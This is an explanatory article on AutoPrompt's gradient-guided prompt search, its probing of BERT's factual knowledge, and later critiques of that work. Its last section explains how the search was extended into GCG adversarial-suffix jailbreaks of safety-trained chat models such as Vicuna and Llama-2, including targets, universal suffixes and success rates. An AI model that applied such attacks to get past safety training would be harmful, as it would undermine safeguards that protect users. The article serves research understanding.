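# AutoPrompt (2020): gradient-guided prompt search and its path to automated jailbreaks

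## How AutoPrompt searches for a prompt, and where the search came from

AutoPrompt takes a language model and some labelled examples, and automatically searches for a short string of words that, placed beside each example, makes the model more likely to give the right answer. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) presented it at EMNLP, in *AutoPrompt*, as a way to find out what a model had learned from its training text. *LatentPrompt* (2025) calls it the pioneer of gradient-guided prompt search, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) places it before the later methods that look for instructions in ordinary English. In security research, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used what they describe as "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method" to get safety-trained chat models to comply with requests they would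 normally refuse.

### Asking a model to fill in a blank

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT at Google with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. To train this masked language model, they picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, blanked out most of these, and had the network recover the originals from the text on both sides. This exercise, known as the cloze task, dates back to 1953.

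A model with this training will fill in any blank, so a researcher can test it on facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues took facts from Wikidata and other collections and wrote a sentence pattern by hand for each kind of fact. "Dante was born in", followed by a blank, tests for a place of birth. If the model predicts "Florence", it counts as knowing the fact. They noticed that changing the wording raised or lowered the results for some kinds of fact, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, since a model that fails on one wording might succeed on another that nobody tried.

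Shin and colleagues wanted to find prompts without having to guess at the phrasing. They preferred prompts to fine-tuning and probing classifiers. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a task, makes it hard to tell what the model knew beforehand from what it has just learned. A probing classifier (a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as its input) has learned parameters of its own, so it can score well on knowledge that the model lacks. A prompt adds no parameters, but somebody has to write it, and for some tasks it is far from obvious what to write. For example, it is hard to think of a sentence with a gap in it that would get BERT to indicate that one statement contradicts another.

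### Why words cannot change by degrees

A model represents each input token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Any score the model computes from those numbers, such as the probability of the right answer, has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the numbers raises the score fastest and the rate at which the score rises. One run of the model, called a forward pass, computes the score. One backward pass, which works through the model in reverse, then computes the gradient. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights.

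An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph needs only the gradient to see whether to make each pixel a little brighter or darker, and the result is still a photograph. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this. If a program moves the embedding of "good" one hundredth of the way toward that of "terrific", the new list of numbers doesn't match any token in the vocabulary.

Trying every possible prompt is also impractical. Testing every token in one position of a BERT prompt would take about 30,000 forward passes, and each additional position multiplies that number by another 30,000. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate that a 30-token passage drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 has about 10^135 possible sequences.

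### HotFlip and universal triggers

The way round this came from work on fooling text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that sorted news items by topic and took its input character by character. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a column of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. Swapping character *a* for character *b* then means taking one away from the entry for *a* and adding one to the entry for *b*. If *J* is the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at the task), the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of what the swap would do:

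$$\text{estimated change in loss} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to predict the effect of replacing one token with another, not to adjust the prompt in small steps. One forward and one backward pass give predictions for every possible swap at every position. Computing the effects exactly would require a separate forward pass for each swap.

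To make several changes in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partly edited texts at each stage and extends all of them. Their attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the news items they tried, even when they counted only mistakes the classifier made with 0.9 confidence. Swapping whole words succeeded much less often. Because a swapped word can change a sentence's meaning, and with it the correct label, they allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech. Under those rules they could make only 41 adversarial examples from a set of film-review sentences, 2% of the ones the model had classified correctly.

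Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the idea of editing the text. They left each input whole and put extra tokens in front of it, and they asked for one sequence that would work on every input. They call such a sequence a universal adversarial trigger. Formally, the search looks for the trigger that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\right]$$

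where *t* is an input from the dataset, *t_adv* is the trigger in front of it, *f* is the model, and the loss is low when the model outputs the attacker's chosen label *ỹ*. The expectation sign means an average over inputs, and this is what makes the trigger universal.

The search starts from the word "the" repeated several times. It averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of inputs and applies the HotFlip estimate to embeddings. For a trigger position whose current embedding is **e**, it ranks every token's embedding **e′** by (**e′** − **e**) · ∇L, lowest first. It then runs the model on the top few candidates for each position, moving left to right with a beam search. Wallace and colleagues also tried the image-style alternative, a small step along the gradient followed by rounding to the nearest real token, and found that it converged more slowly.

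In one experiment, they tried to make a sentiment classifier call positive film reviews negative. They barred words that carry sentiment, since those would have made the task trivial. Prepending three words cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a single word cut it to 46%. Beam search made little difference against classifiers but helped a good deal against reading-comprehension models. Testing more of the gradient's candidates at each position made a large difference to the sentiment attack.

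### The AutoPrompt algorithm

Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh co-wrote both papers, and the AutoPrompt search is a close variant of the trigger search. The trigger search lowers the loss for a label the attacker wants, which is usually wrong, while AutoPrompt raises the probability of the correct label for each example. Both searches change only the added tokens, not the model's weights.

The user begins with a template that sets the order of the input, the trigger tokens, and the blank that the model has to fill. For film reviews, the review comes first, then a few trigger slots, then the blank. For pairs of sentences, the blank and the triggers go between the two sentences. For facts, the subject comes first (the name of a musician, say), and the search finds a separate set of triggers for each type of fact. Within a task, all inputs share the same triggers. Every trigger slot starts out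 holding the mask token, which BERT uses to mark a blank, so the template needs a separate symbol for the blank that will hold the answer. In ucinlp's *AutoPrompt*, the public code for the method, the user types the template as a single line of text with marked slots.

Next the model's guess at a word has to become a guess at a class. For facts this is simple, because the answer is itself a token. For sentiment, Shin and colleagues give each class a set of label tokens and add up their probabilities:

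$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

If the set for "positive" contained only "marvelous" and "wonderful", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03 at the blank, the positive class would get 0.07.

The search then improves the triggers one position at a time. On a batch of training examples it computes the gradient of the logarithm of the correct label's probability with respect to the embedding in that position. It scores every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of the token's embedding with this gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and keeps the *k* highest as the candidate set:

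$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})\right]$$

This is the trigger paper's formula with the sign reversed and the current token's embedding omitted. The omission doesn't change the ranking, because including the embedding would subtract the same amount from every candidate's score.

AutoPrompt's gradient estimate appears to be no more accurate than HotFlip's. AutoPrompt takes the gradient with respect to embeddings and HotFlip takes it with respect to one-hot vectors, but a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the model's embedding table. By the chain rule, the one-hot gradient's entry for a token therefore equals the dot product in the formula above. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) seems mistaken in crediting AutoPrompt with a more accurate estimate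 for using embeddings. It also notes that AutoPrompt tests several candidates per step, which is a real difference from the basic HotFlip swap, although the trigger search already did this.

Producing the candidate set takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. Testing it takes *k* forward passes. The program puts each candidate into the slot, runs the model on a separate batch of data, and keeps the candidate that gives the correct labels the highest probability. In the sentiment experiments *k* was 10 or 100, whereas checking the full vocabulary would take tens of thousands of passes. The search still required a lot of computation by the standards of 2020. Shin and colleagues repeated it over many settings for the sentiment task, which took two days on eight graphics cards.

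A search like this can drift towards triggers that happen to suit the latest batch. To guard against this, the program tests the current prompt on held-out development data after every iteration and returns the best prompt from the whole run. The reported scores come from a third set of examples.

The search doesn't reward grammar or sense. For example, the best sentiment prompt for RoBERTa, a larger model of the same type as BERT, puts the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. Shin and colleagues note that the method would extend easily to models that write text from left to right, such as chat models, provided the blank came last.

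### Choosing the label tokens

The algorithm so far takes the label tokens as given. A person can easily think of words for a good review, but it is harder to choose single words to fill a blank that would mean one sentence follows from another. Shin and colleagues automate this choice too, in a separate step before the trigger search.

AutoPrompt first runs the training examples through the model and records the vector **h** that the model computes at the blank in each one. It then trains a logistic classifier to predict an example's class from **h**. The classifier learns a weight vector **y** and an offset β for each class, and the class's probability grows with **h** · **y** + β.

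In the second step, AutoPrompt feeds the same classifier the model's output embedding for each word in the vocabulary, a kind of input the classifier was not trained on. The words that score highest for a class become its label tokens. This works because the model, when filling a blank, gives higher probability to words whose output embeddings have a larger dot product with **h**. Word vectors and blank vectors are therefore in the same space, and when an example belongs to a class, the model tends to fill the blank with words whose vectors lie in the direction of that class's vector **y**.

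The procedure finds sensible label tokens for some classes but not others. For positive reviews it finds "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop", and for negative ones "worse" and "incompetence". For contradiction between sentences it finds "Nobody" and "nor", but its tokens for "entailment" and "neutral" are mostly word fragments with no visible connection to those labels. Using three label tokens per class instead of one raised sentiment accuracy by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the number of trigger tokens had little effect.

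### A worked example, and how far to trust the gradient

In a made-up example, embeddings have two entries, the vocabulary offers four possible replacements for a trigger token, and *k* is 2. The gradient of the log-probability of the correct label is (0.5, −0.2).

| Token | Embedding | Score (dot product) | Label probability when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| B | (0, −3) | 0.6 | 0.68 |
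| C | (1, 2) | 0.1 | not tested |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.7 | not tested |

For B the score is 0 × 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.2) = 0.6. A and B have the two highest scores, so they form the candidate set, and the program runs the model once with each. B performs better, although its gradient score was well below A's. Choosing the token with the highest score, without running the model on both, would have produced the worse prompt.

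To see how the estimate can go wrong, suppose also that the current token's embedding is (0, 0) and that the correct label has a probability of 0.5 before the swap. The score is then the predicted rise in the log-probability. For A the predicted rise is 1.0, which would multiply the probability by about 2.7 and take it to 1.36, above the maximum possible value of 1. The error arises because the gradient is the slope at the current token's embedding, and the formula extends that slope in a straight line to another token, which may be far away, while the model's real response curves in between. Wu and colleagues make the same diagnosis. In their own search for tokens that make models malfunction, they consider only the current token's nearest neighbours, where the straight line is more accurate.

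Measurements on real models support this. Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking with the true one in an attack on a retrieval model, the part of a search engine that matches passages to queries. The gradient picked out the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used this kind of search for interpretability, looking for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Among the gradient's better-ranked tokens, those near the very top were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those further down, though the improvements they did bring were sometimes unusually large. Many tokens to which the model gave a high probability in context were also improvements even though the gradient ranked them low. These were most often punctuation and formatting tokens.

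BERT's percentages may well differ, since these models and objectives are quite unlike those in the AutoPrompt paper. But the pattern fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that their attack improved when they tested more candidates. The gradient is useful for cutting a vocabulary of thousands down to a shortlist but rather poor at ordering that shortlist, so much of the selection depends on the forward passes.

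The search can only choose from the candidates that the gradient shortlists. In the example above, token C might have given a probability of 0.75, but the search would never have tested it. It also greedily settles one position at a time, keeping the best immediate gain, so it can miss a pair of swaps that help only in combination. Su and colleagues describe how a HotFlip-type search can stall, retrying the same failed candidates once no single swap helps. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoPrompt is "sometimes brittle" for this sort of reason, and they leave better search methods to future work.

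## What AutoPrompt drew out of BERT and RoBERTa, and what the controls showed

AutoPrompt doesn't change the model's weights, so Shin and colleagues take a right answer from BERT as a sign of knowledge from pretraining. Like Petroni and colleagues, they treat a prompt's score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, which a better prompt can raise. They argue that a probing classifier can't provide such a bound because it may have learned the task from its own training examples. The lower-bound argument assumes that the prompt itself contributes no answers, and later criticism of AutoPrompt mostly concerns that assumption.

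### Sentiment and natural language inference

Shin and colleagues tested BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (355 million). They used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, to test sentiment classification. Before running the search, they wrote a prompt by hand for comparison. It consisted of the review followed by "this movie was" and a blank, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as label tokens.

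Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). AutoPrompt used SICK-E, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs labelled by hand. Because 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, it also used two balanced versions, one with all three classes and one with only contradiction and entailment. The linear probe in the table is a classifier whose input is the average of the model's internal token vectors.

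| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | Manual prompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 82.3% | 63.2% | 83.4% | 93.5% |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa | 91.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% | 96.7% |
| Inference, three balanced classes | BERT | 55.4% | – | 49.5% | 84.0% |
| Inference, three balanced classes | RoBERTa | 69.3% | – | 49.4% | – |
| Inference, two balanced classes | BERT | 85.7% | – | 91.9% | 95.6% |
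| Inference, two balanced classes | RoBERTa | 87.3% | – | 91.1% | – |

The sentiment result for RoBERTa is impressive, since a few odd words brought the unmodified model to within about five points of its fine-tuned score and past the probe. RoBERTa beat its probe again on the three-way inference task, this time by 20 points, where guessing gets 33.3%. Shin and colleagues call the two-way result comparable to fine-tuned BERT, which seems generous, since the better of their two scores is eight points lower and both probes also scored higher. On the original, unbalanced SICK-E, RoBERTa reached 65.0%, not far above the 56.7% from always answering "neutral".

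Performance also varied by class. On the balanced three-way task, RoBERTa's "contradiction" answers were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for "entailment" and 57.3% for "neutral". Only contradiction had sensible label tokens, and Shin and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt may work better for concepts that ordinary words express easily.

On two further datasets, QQP (pairs of questions that may be paraphrases) and RTE (another entailment test), neither manual prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance in preliminary runs. Shin and colleagues don't conclude that BERT has no knowledge of paraphrase or entailment, because prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. This is a limitation of the method, which can provide evidence that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. Still, the RTE result suggests that success on SICK-E doesn't show a general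 grasp of entailment.

Unlike handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt needs labelled examples. Shin and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, but the version they presented at EMNLP had a bug in this experiment. In the corrected figure, fine-tuning does better on sentiment. On three-way inference, AutoPrompt matches fine-tuned BERT and clearly beats fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose training sometimes failed altogether. The paper's introduction still makes the broader claim that AutoPrompt is more accurate than fine-tuning when data are scarce.

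### Facts about the world

LAMA is a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts from Petroni and colleagues. The part used in later work covers 41 Wikidata relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts and one handwritten prompt per relation. Every answer is a single token. With these prompts, BERT's precision-at-1, the share of facts for which its first guess is right, is 31.1%.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise this lower bound with prompts in ordinary English. They mined Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact, and they paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. Small changes mattered a lot. For example, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt for a sportsperson's position raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. Their prompt collection,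 LPAQA, reached 34.1% with one prompt per relation and 39.6% with a weighted combination of many. They also tried searching with gradients but abandoned it because it was unstable.

For each relation, Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 additional facts that were not in the LAMA test and used them to search for a prompt. BERT scored 43.3% on the test with seven trigger tokens and 42.9% with five. To keep the search from inflating scores by putting common answers in the prompt, they excluded proper nouns and every answer in the training facts from the trigger slots. They concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

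RoBERTa, the larger model, scored 40.0% on the facts that both models could answer in one token, while BERT scored 45.2%. Shin and colleagues point out that these scores are only lower bounds on what each model knows, so RoBERTa's lower score doesn't mean that it knows less.

They then put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, to test whether the model could extract the answer. BERT got 90.7% right, compared with 58.0% for a supervised system built for the task in 2017. To check whether BERT was using the sentence or facts learned in pretraining, they altered the sentences and the correct answers to match. One now said that the actor Ryo Kase was born in Yorkshire instead of Yokohama. Even after a new prompt search on the altered data, BERT's accuracy fell to 56.4% and RoBERTa's fell from 60.3% to 29.0%, while the supervised system's barely changed, at 58.8%. BERT's lead over that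 system had come from facts learned in pretraining. On the altered data, BERT was still about twice as accurate with AutoPrompt's prompts as with manual ones (28.0%).

### Learning the answers from the training facts

The 43.3% on LAMA had no comparable check. LAMA comes with no training data, so a person who writes a prompt like "was born in" can't tune it to the answers. AutoPrompt uses training data, but argues that the training facts are about different people and places, so knowing where Dante was born, for example, shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

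Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that such facts do help, because the answers are so lopsided. French is the answer to 60% of the native-language questions and Antarctica to 72% of the questions about continents. A program that always gives the commonest answer in AutoPrompt's training facts scores 17.3% on LAMA. They also fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, which starts from how common an answer *o* is for the relation *r* and adjusts for each token *w* in the subject's name:

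$$P(o \mid s, r) = P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(o \mid w_i)$$

This classifier learns, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scores 24.6% on LAMA without any language model, compared with 31.1% for BERT with manual prompts.

To test whether a prompt search exploits these patterns, as a classifier can, Zhong and colleagues ran the search on partly and fully randomised copies of BERT. In the random-embeddings control, they replaced the input embeddings with random numbers and kept the other layers, which removed what BERT had learned about individual words. In the random-model control, they randomised every parameter, so any correct answer had to come from the training facts.

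AutoPrompt did poorly in both controls, which counts in its favour. With random embeddings it averaged about 4% across the 41 relations, and most of that came from four of them (continent, player's position, genre and native language). On the fully random model it scored 0%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that a random network is hard to search, and that AutoPrompt exploits the training facts better with the real BERT. They show that, for six relations, AutoPrompt's prompt makes the real BERT produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. BERT predicts jazz as nearly every musician's genre and IBM as nearly every employer.

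The clearest example is the relation "position held". AutoPrompt's prompt consists of the person's name, "explorers voting municipal", an arrow symbol and "consecrated", then the blank. BERT fills the blank with "bishop" for every person in the test. About 27% of them were bishops, so the prompt scores 27.2%, while the manual prompt "has the position of" scores 8.0%. If these scores are treated as lower bounds on BERT's knowledge of who held what office, AutoPrompt raises the bound by 19 points, even though BERT's answer is the same for everyone. The ban on answers in the trigger slots didn't prevent this, because "consecrated" is not itself an answer.

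### What is left of the gain

To estimate how much of the improvement is of this kind, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts gets it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, BERT fine-tuned after its embeddings were randomised, or BERT fine-tuned after all its parameters were randomised. They re-ran the published five-token prompts, which scored slightly lower than in the original paper because the vocabulary differed. OptiPrompt, in the last column, is their own method.

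| Facts | Number of facts | Manual | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 34,039 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scores 26.7 points higher than manual prompts on easy facts and 2.4 points higher on hard ones. The relations have different mixes of easy and hard facts, so the overall gain has to be calculated relation by relation. Of that 11.1-point gain, about 9.6 points come from easy facts and 1.5 from hard ones.

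About half of that 1.5 comes from a single relation, country of citizenship, where the manual prompt scores 0%. It asks BERT to complete "is … citizen", and BERT tends to supply an adjective such as "Danish" where LAMA's answer is the name of a country. Here the lower-bound argument works as Shin and colleagues intended, because BERT contained more knowledge than the manual prompt could show. AutoPrompt gets 43.1% of the hard citizenship facts and LPAQA's prompt gets 31.9%, so the searched prompt also beat one in decent English.

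For relations about capital cities, by contrast, manual prompts retrieve 68.0% of the facts and AutoPrompt only 58.0%. Nearly every answer in these relations is different, so the training facts are almost useless for guessing new ones (Naive Bayes scores 0.3%).

The split between easy and hard facts only roughly separates predictable facts from those that require recall. BERT may well know many of the easy facts, since manual prompts get 41.5% of them without any training data, so some of the 9.6 points could be real recall. Some hard facts may also be predictable from patterns that the three models missed.

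Another check is to spread the answers evenly, so that favouring one answer barely raises the score. Jiang and colleagues had done something similar before AutoPrompt appeared. When they weighted each distinct answer equally, the three-point gain from their best single prompt for the smaller BERT disappeared (22.8% before and after).

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a test called WIKI-UNI with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but with each answer occurring equally often. With manual prompts, the larger BERT's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The spread of its guesses hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers for a relation made up 52% of its guesses, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. Cao and colleagues also blanked out the subject, so that BERT had only the prompt, and found that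 the types of prompt whose most likely answers best matched LAMA's answers also scored highest on LAMA.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, ran AutoPrompt's published prompts on WIKI-UNI and got 20.6% from the smaller BERT, against 20.0% with manual prompts. With RoBERTa, AutoPrompt scored slightly lower than manual prompts, at 18.8% against 20.1%. They then tried to correct the LAMA scores by subtracting the vector that BERT computes at the blank when the subject is missing from the vector it computes there for the full question. This lowered AutoPrompt's score from 43.9% to 33.4% and the manual prompts' score from 37.1% to 32.4%.

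These comparisons may slightly understate AutoPrompt's benefit, because Xu and colleagues let the model choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities for a place of birth. This leaves out any gain from steering BERT from "Danish" to a country, which is one of the useful things AutoPrompt did. Even so, their results agree with the split into easy and hard facts in showing that most of the improvement on LAMA came from fitting the distribution of its answers.

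### Prompts that are not made of words

OptiPrompt fills the trigger positions with a few free vectors instead of tokens, each a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, and adjusts them by ordinary gradient descent. It needs no candidate set, because the vectors don't have to match anything in the vocabulary. It scores 33.0% on hard facts, 6.3 points above AutoPrompt, and Xu and colleagues found it ahead on WIKI-UNI too, with 23.1%. This suggests that BERT holds some facts that AutoPrompt's search over words did not retrieve.

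But free vectors are also better at absorbing the training facts. OptiPrompt scored about 20% on the fully random model, where AutoPrompt scored nothing.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reproduced this contrast in a setting small enough to check every token prompt. They trained networks to predict the flips of coins with unknown biases, then looked for a six-position prefix that would prepare the network for one particular coin. The best of the 64 possible token prefixes fell short of ideal prediction, while continuous vectors reached it. On two other coin tasks, continuous vectors brought even an untrained transformer's predictions close to the ideal, but token prefixes were ineffective. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved more generally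 that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class if given a suitable continuous prompt, and that a longer prompt allows a closer approximation. The prompt in their construction supplies the knowledge by encoding sample values of the function, and the network only interpolates between them.

Continuous prompts don't always work that way. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examines a 256-vector prompt for mathematics, tuned to make a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a version trained with reinforcement learning. The prompt brought the model's predictions most of the way to those of the trained version, mainly by making it check intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same checking didn't reproduce this. That looks more like drawing out an existing ability than adding one, though the comparison with the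 trained version doesn't establish where the checking habit came from.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model learned something new or used what it already had, because scores improve in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning and proposes measuring, in bits, how much predictive information the parameters have absorbed from the training data.

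Five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most about 74 bits, since it takes about 15 bits to specify each token. AutoPrompt's prompts can therefore encode a bias toward one answer and perhaps a few broad tendencies, but not hundreds of separate facts. On LAMA, though, a bias toward one answer was often enough to raise the score.

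## AutoPrompt's search tested as an attack on chat models

A prompt that makes BERT answer "bishop" for everyone is a poor test of knowledge, but it has a property that attackers want, which is pushing a model toward one output regardless of the rest of the input. Wallace and colleagues' 2019 triggers had already had this effect on classifiers. By 2023 the interesting targets were safety-trained chat models, and searches of this kind seemed too weak to break them.

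### Weak attacks or strong models?

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA resembles AutoPrompt but averages the gradient over several possible tokens for a position instead of using only the current token. GBDA gives each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusts the distributions by gradient descent, and draws real tokens from them.

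The searches could change up to 30 tokens in a user's message and had to make the model produce particular toxic words in an otherwise innocent conversation. A fixed marker follows the user's text and opens the model's turn, so the attacker doesn't control the tokens just before the reply. With the trigger tokens at the end of the message, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, and 61% of the time on a version of LLaMA trained to chat. On Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative whose training also discouraged harmful replies, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

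These low scores could mean either that safety training works or that the searches are bad. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles that they knew had solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million token sequences placed before a passage from Wikipedia and noted continuations that appeared about once in a million tries. They then used each search to look for any input that would produce the same continuation. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 31% and GBDA 10%.

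The failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence about its safety. Attacks through images, whose pixels can be changed gradually, succeeded every time on chat models that accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too.

### What GCG changed

A month later, Zou and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that paper, presented such a search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix. They say its main elements had all appeared before in similar forms, and credit its success to the combination.

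GCG's target is a reply that opens by agreeing to the request and restating it. The attacker doesn't need to know the harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to answer. Carlini and colleagues had relied on a similar tendency. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a suffix could make the model say "Sure" just by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

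If *x* is the whole input, including the suffix, and the opening consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t_H*, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

This loss is low when the model gives the entire opening a high probability. AutoPrompt used much the same objective but scored the answer at a single blank.

To make one suffix work on many requests, GCG sums the gradients and losses over a set of them, much as the 2019 trigger search averaged over a dataset. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. It can also sum losses over several models, which is meant to help the suffix work on models not used in the search.

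The "simple extension" of AutoPrompt changes the search procedure. AutoPrompt shortlists and tests tokens for one position at a time. GCG shortlists tokens for every position, tests a random sample from all the shortlists together, and makes the single best swap. With 20 trigger positions and 512 tests per step, AutoPrompt runs all 512 tests on one position chosen beforehand, while GCG runs about 26 on each position. Both methods use the same number of forward passes, which take up most of the computation.

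A hypothetical case suggests a possible reason this matters. Suppose that late in a search, only two of the 20 positions still have a swap that would help. AutoPrompt chooses one of those two on a tenth of its steps and wastes all 512 tests on each of the other steps. GCG makes about 51 tests at the two useful positions on every step. Over a long run, both searches test the useful positions equally often, but AutoPrompt concentrates those tests in a tenth of its steps and can keep only one swap from each step.

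### The two searches at equal budget

Zou and colleagues compared the searches on two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Meta's more attack-resistant Llama-2-Chat. They also tested GBDA and PEZ. PEZ keeps a vector at each position that need not match a real token, adjusts it using the gradient at the nearest real token, and rounds it to a token at the end.

In one test, the model had to output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, and the trigger tokens made up the user's entire message. In the others, it had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. For these, the search produced either a separate suffix for each request or a single suffix from 25 requests. Zou and colleagues then tried the single suffix on 100 new requests.

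| Test | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact strings | Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| One suffix per request | Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, new requests | Vicuna | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, new requests | Llama-2 | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

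The "AutoPrompt" in this table is Zou and colleagues' own adaptation. They gave it the same target, budget and multi-request procedure as GCG, so the difference between the last two columns comes from how the search chooses positions. The settings may have exaggerated this difference somewhat, because the gradient shortlisted only 256 tokens per position. AutoPrompt ran 512 tests at one position, so it must have tested some tokens more than once, whereas GCG could draw on 5,120 candidates across all positions. A longer shortlist might have narrowed the gap.

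AutoPrompt's 95% success rate on Vicuna shows that a search method from 2020 could already jailbreak that model, given the right target. ARCA's 8% a month earlier came from a much harder task, because it had to get toxic words into an innocent conversation, while AutoPrompt started with a harmful request and only needed the model to comply. The exact-string test is closer to ARCA's task, and changing the search method made a large difference there, as it did on Llama-2.

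Zou and colleagues suggest why nobody had done this sooner. Earlier work mostly attacked text classifiers, and it matters little if a classifier mislabels gibberish. A chat model's harmful answer is a real failure however strange the input, but models had only recently become capable enough for such answers to be worth extracting.

In the table, GCG's single suffix oddly did better on new requests to Llama-2 (84%) than suffixes made for each request separately (56%). Perhaps a suffix fitted to one request is more likely to produce only the agreeable opening. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GCG outputs in which the model begins with the target phrase and then refuses.

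Their own run of GCG got 54% on Llama-2 and 98% on a newer Vicuna, which agrees well with the per-request figures. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reported 40% and 91%. The 84% figure looks less reliable. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported 44% on Llama-2 with a single GCG suffix, although it used a quarter as many tests per step and a different set of requests.

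### A second comparison, on more models

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the length of the replies alone could change a measured success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths. It tested 18 attack methods on a common set of requests and judged the replies with a classifier that agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Zou was a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check on GCG. *HarmBench* also adapted the older methods using what Zou and colleagues had learned, and its version of the universal adversarial trigger search (UAT) updates each token only once.

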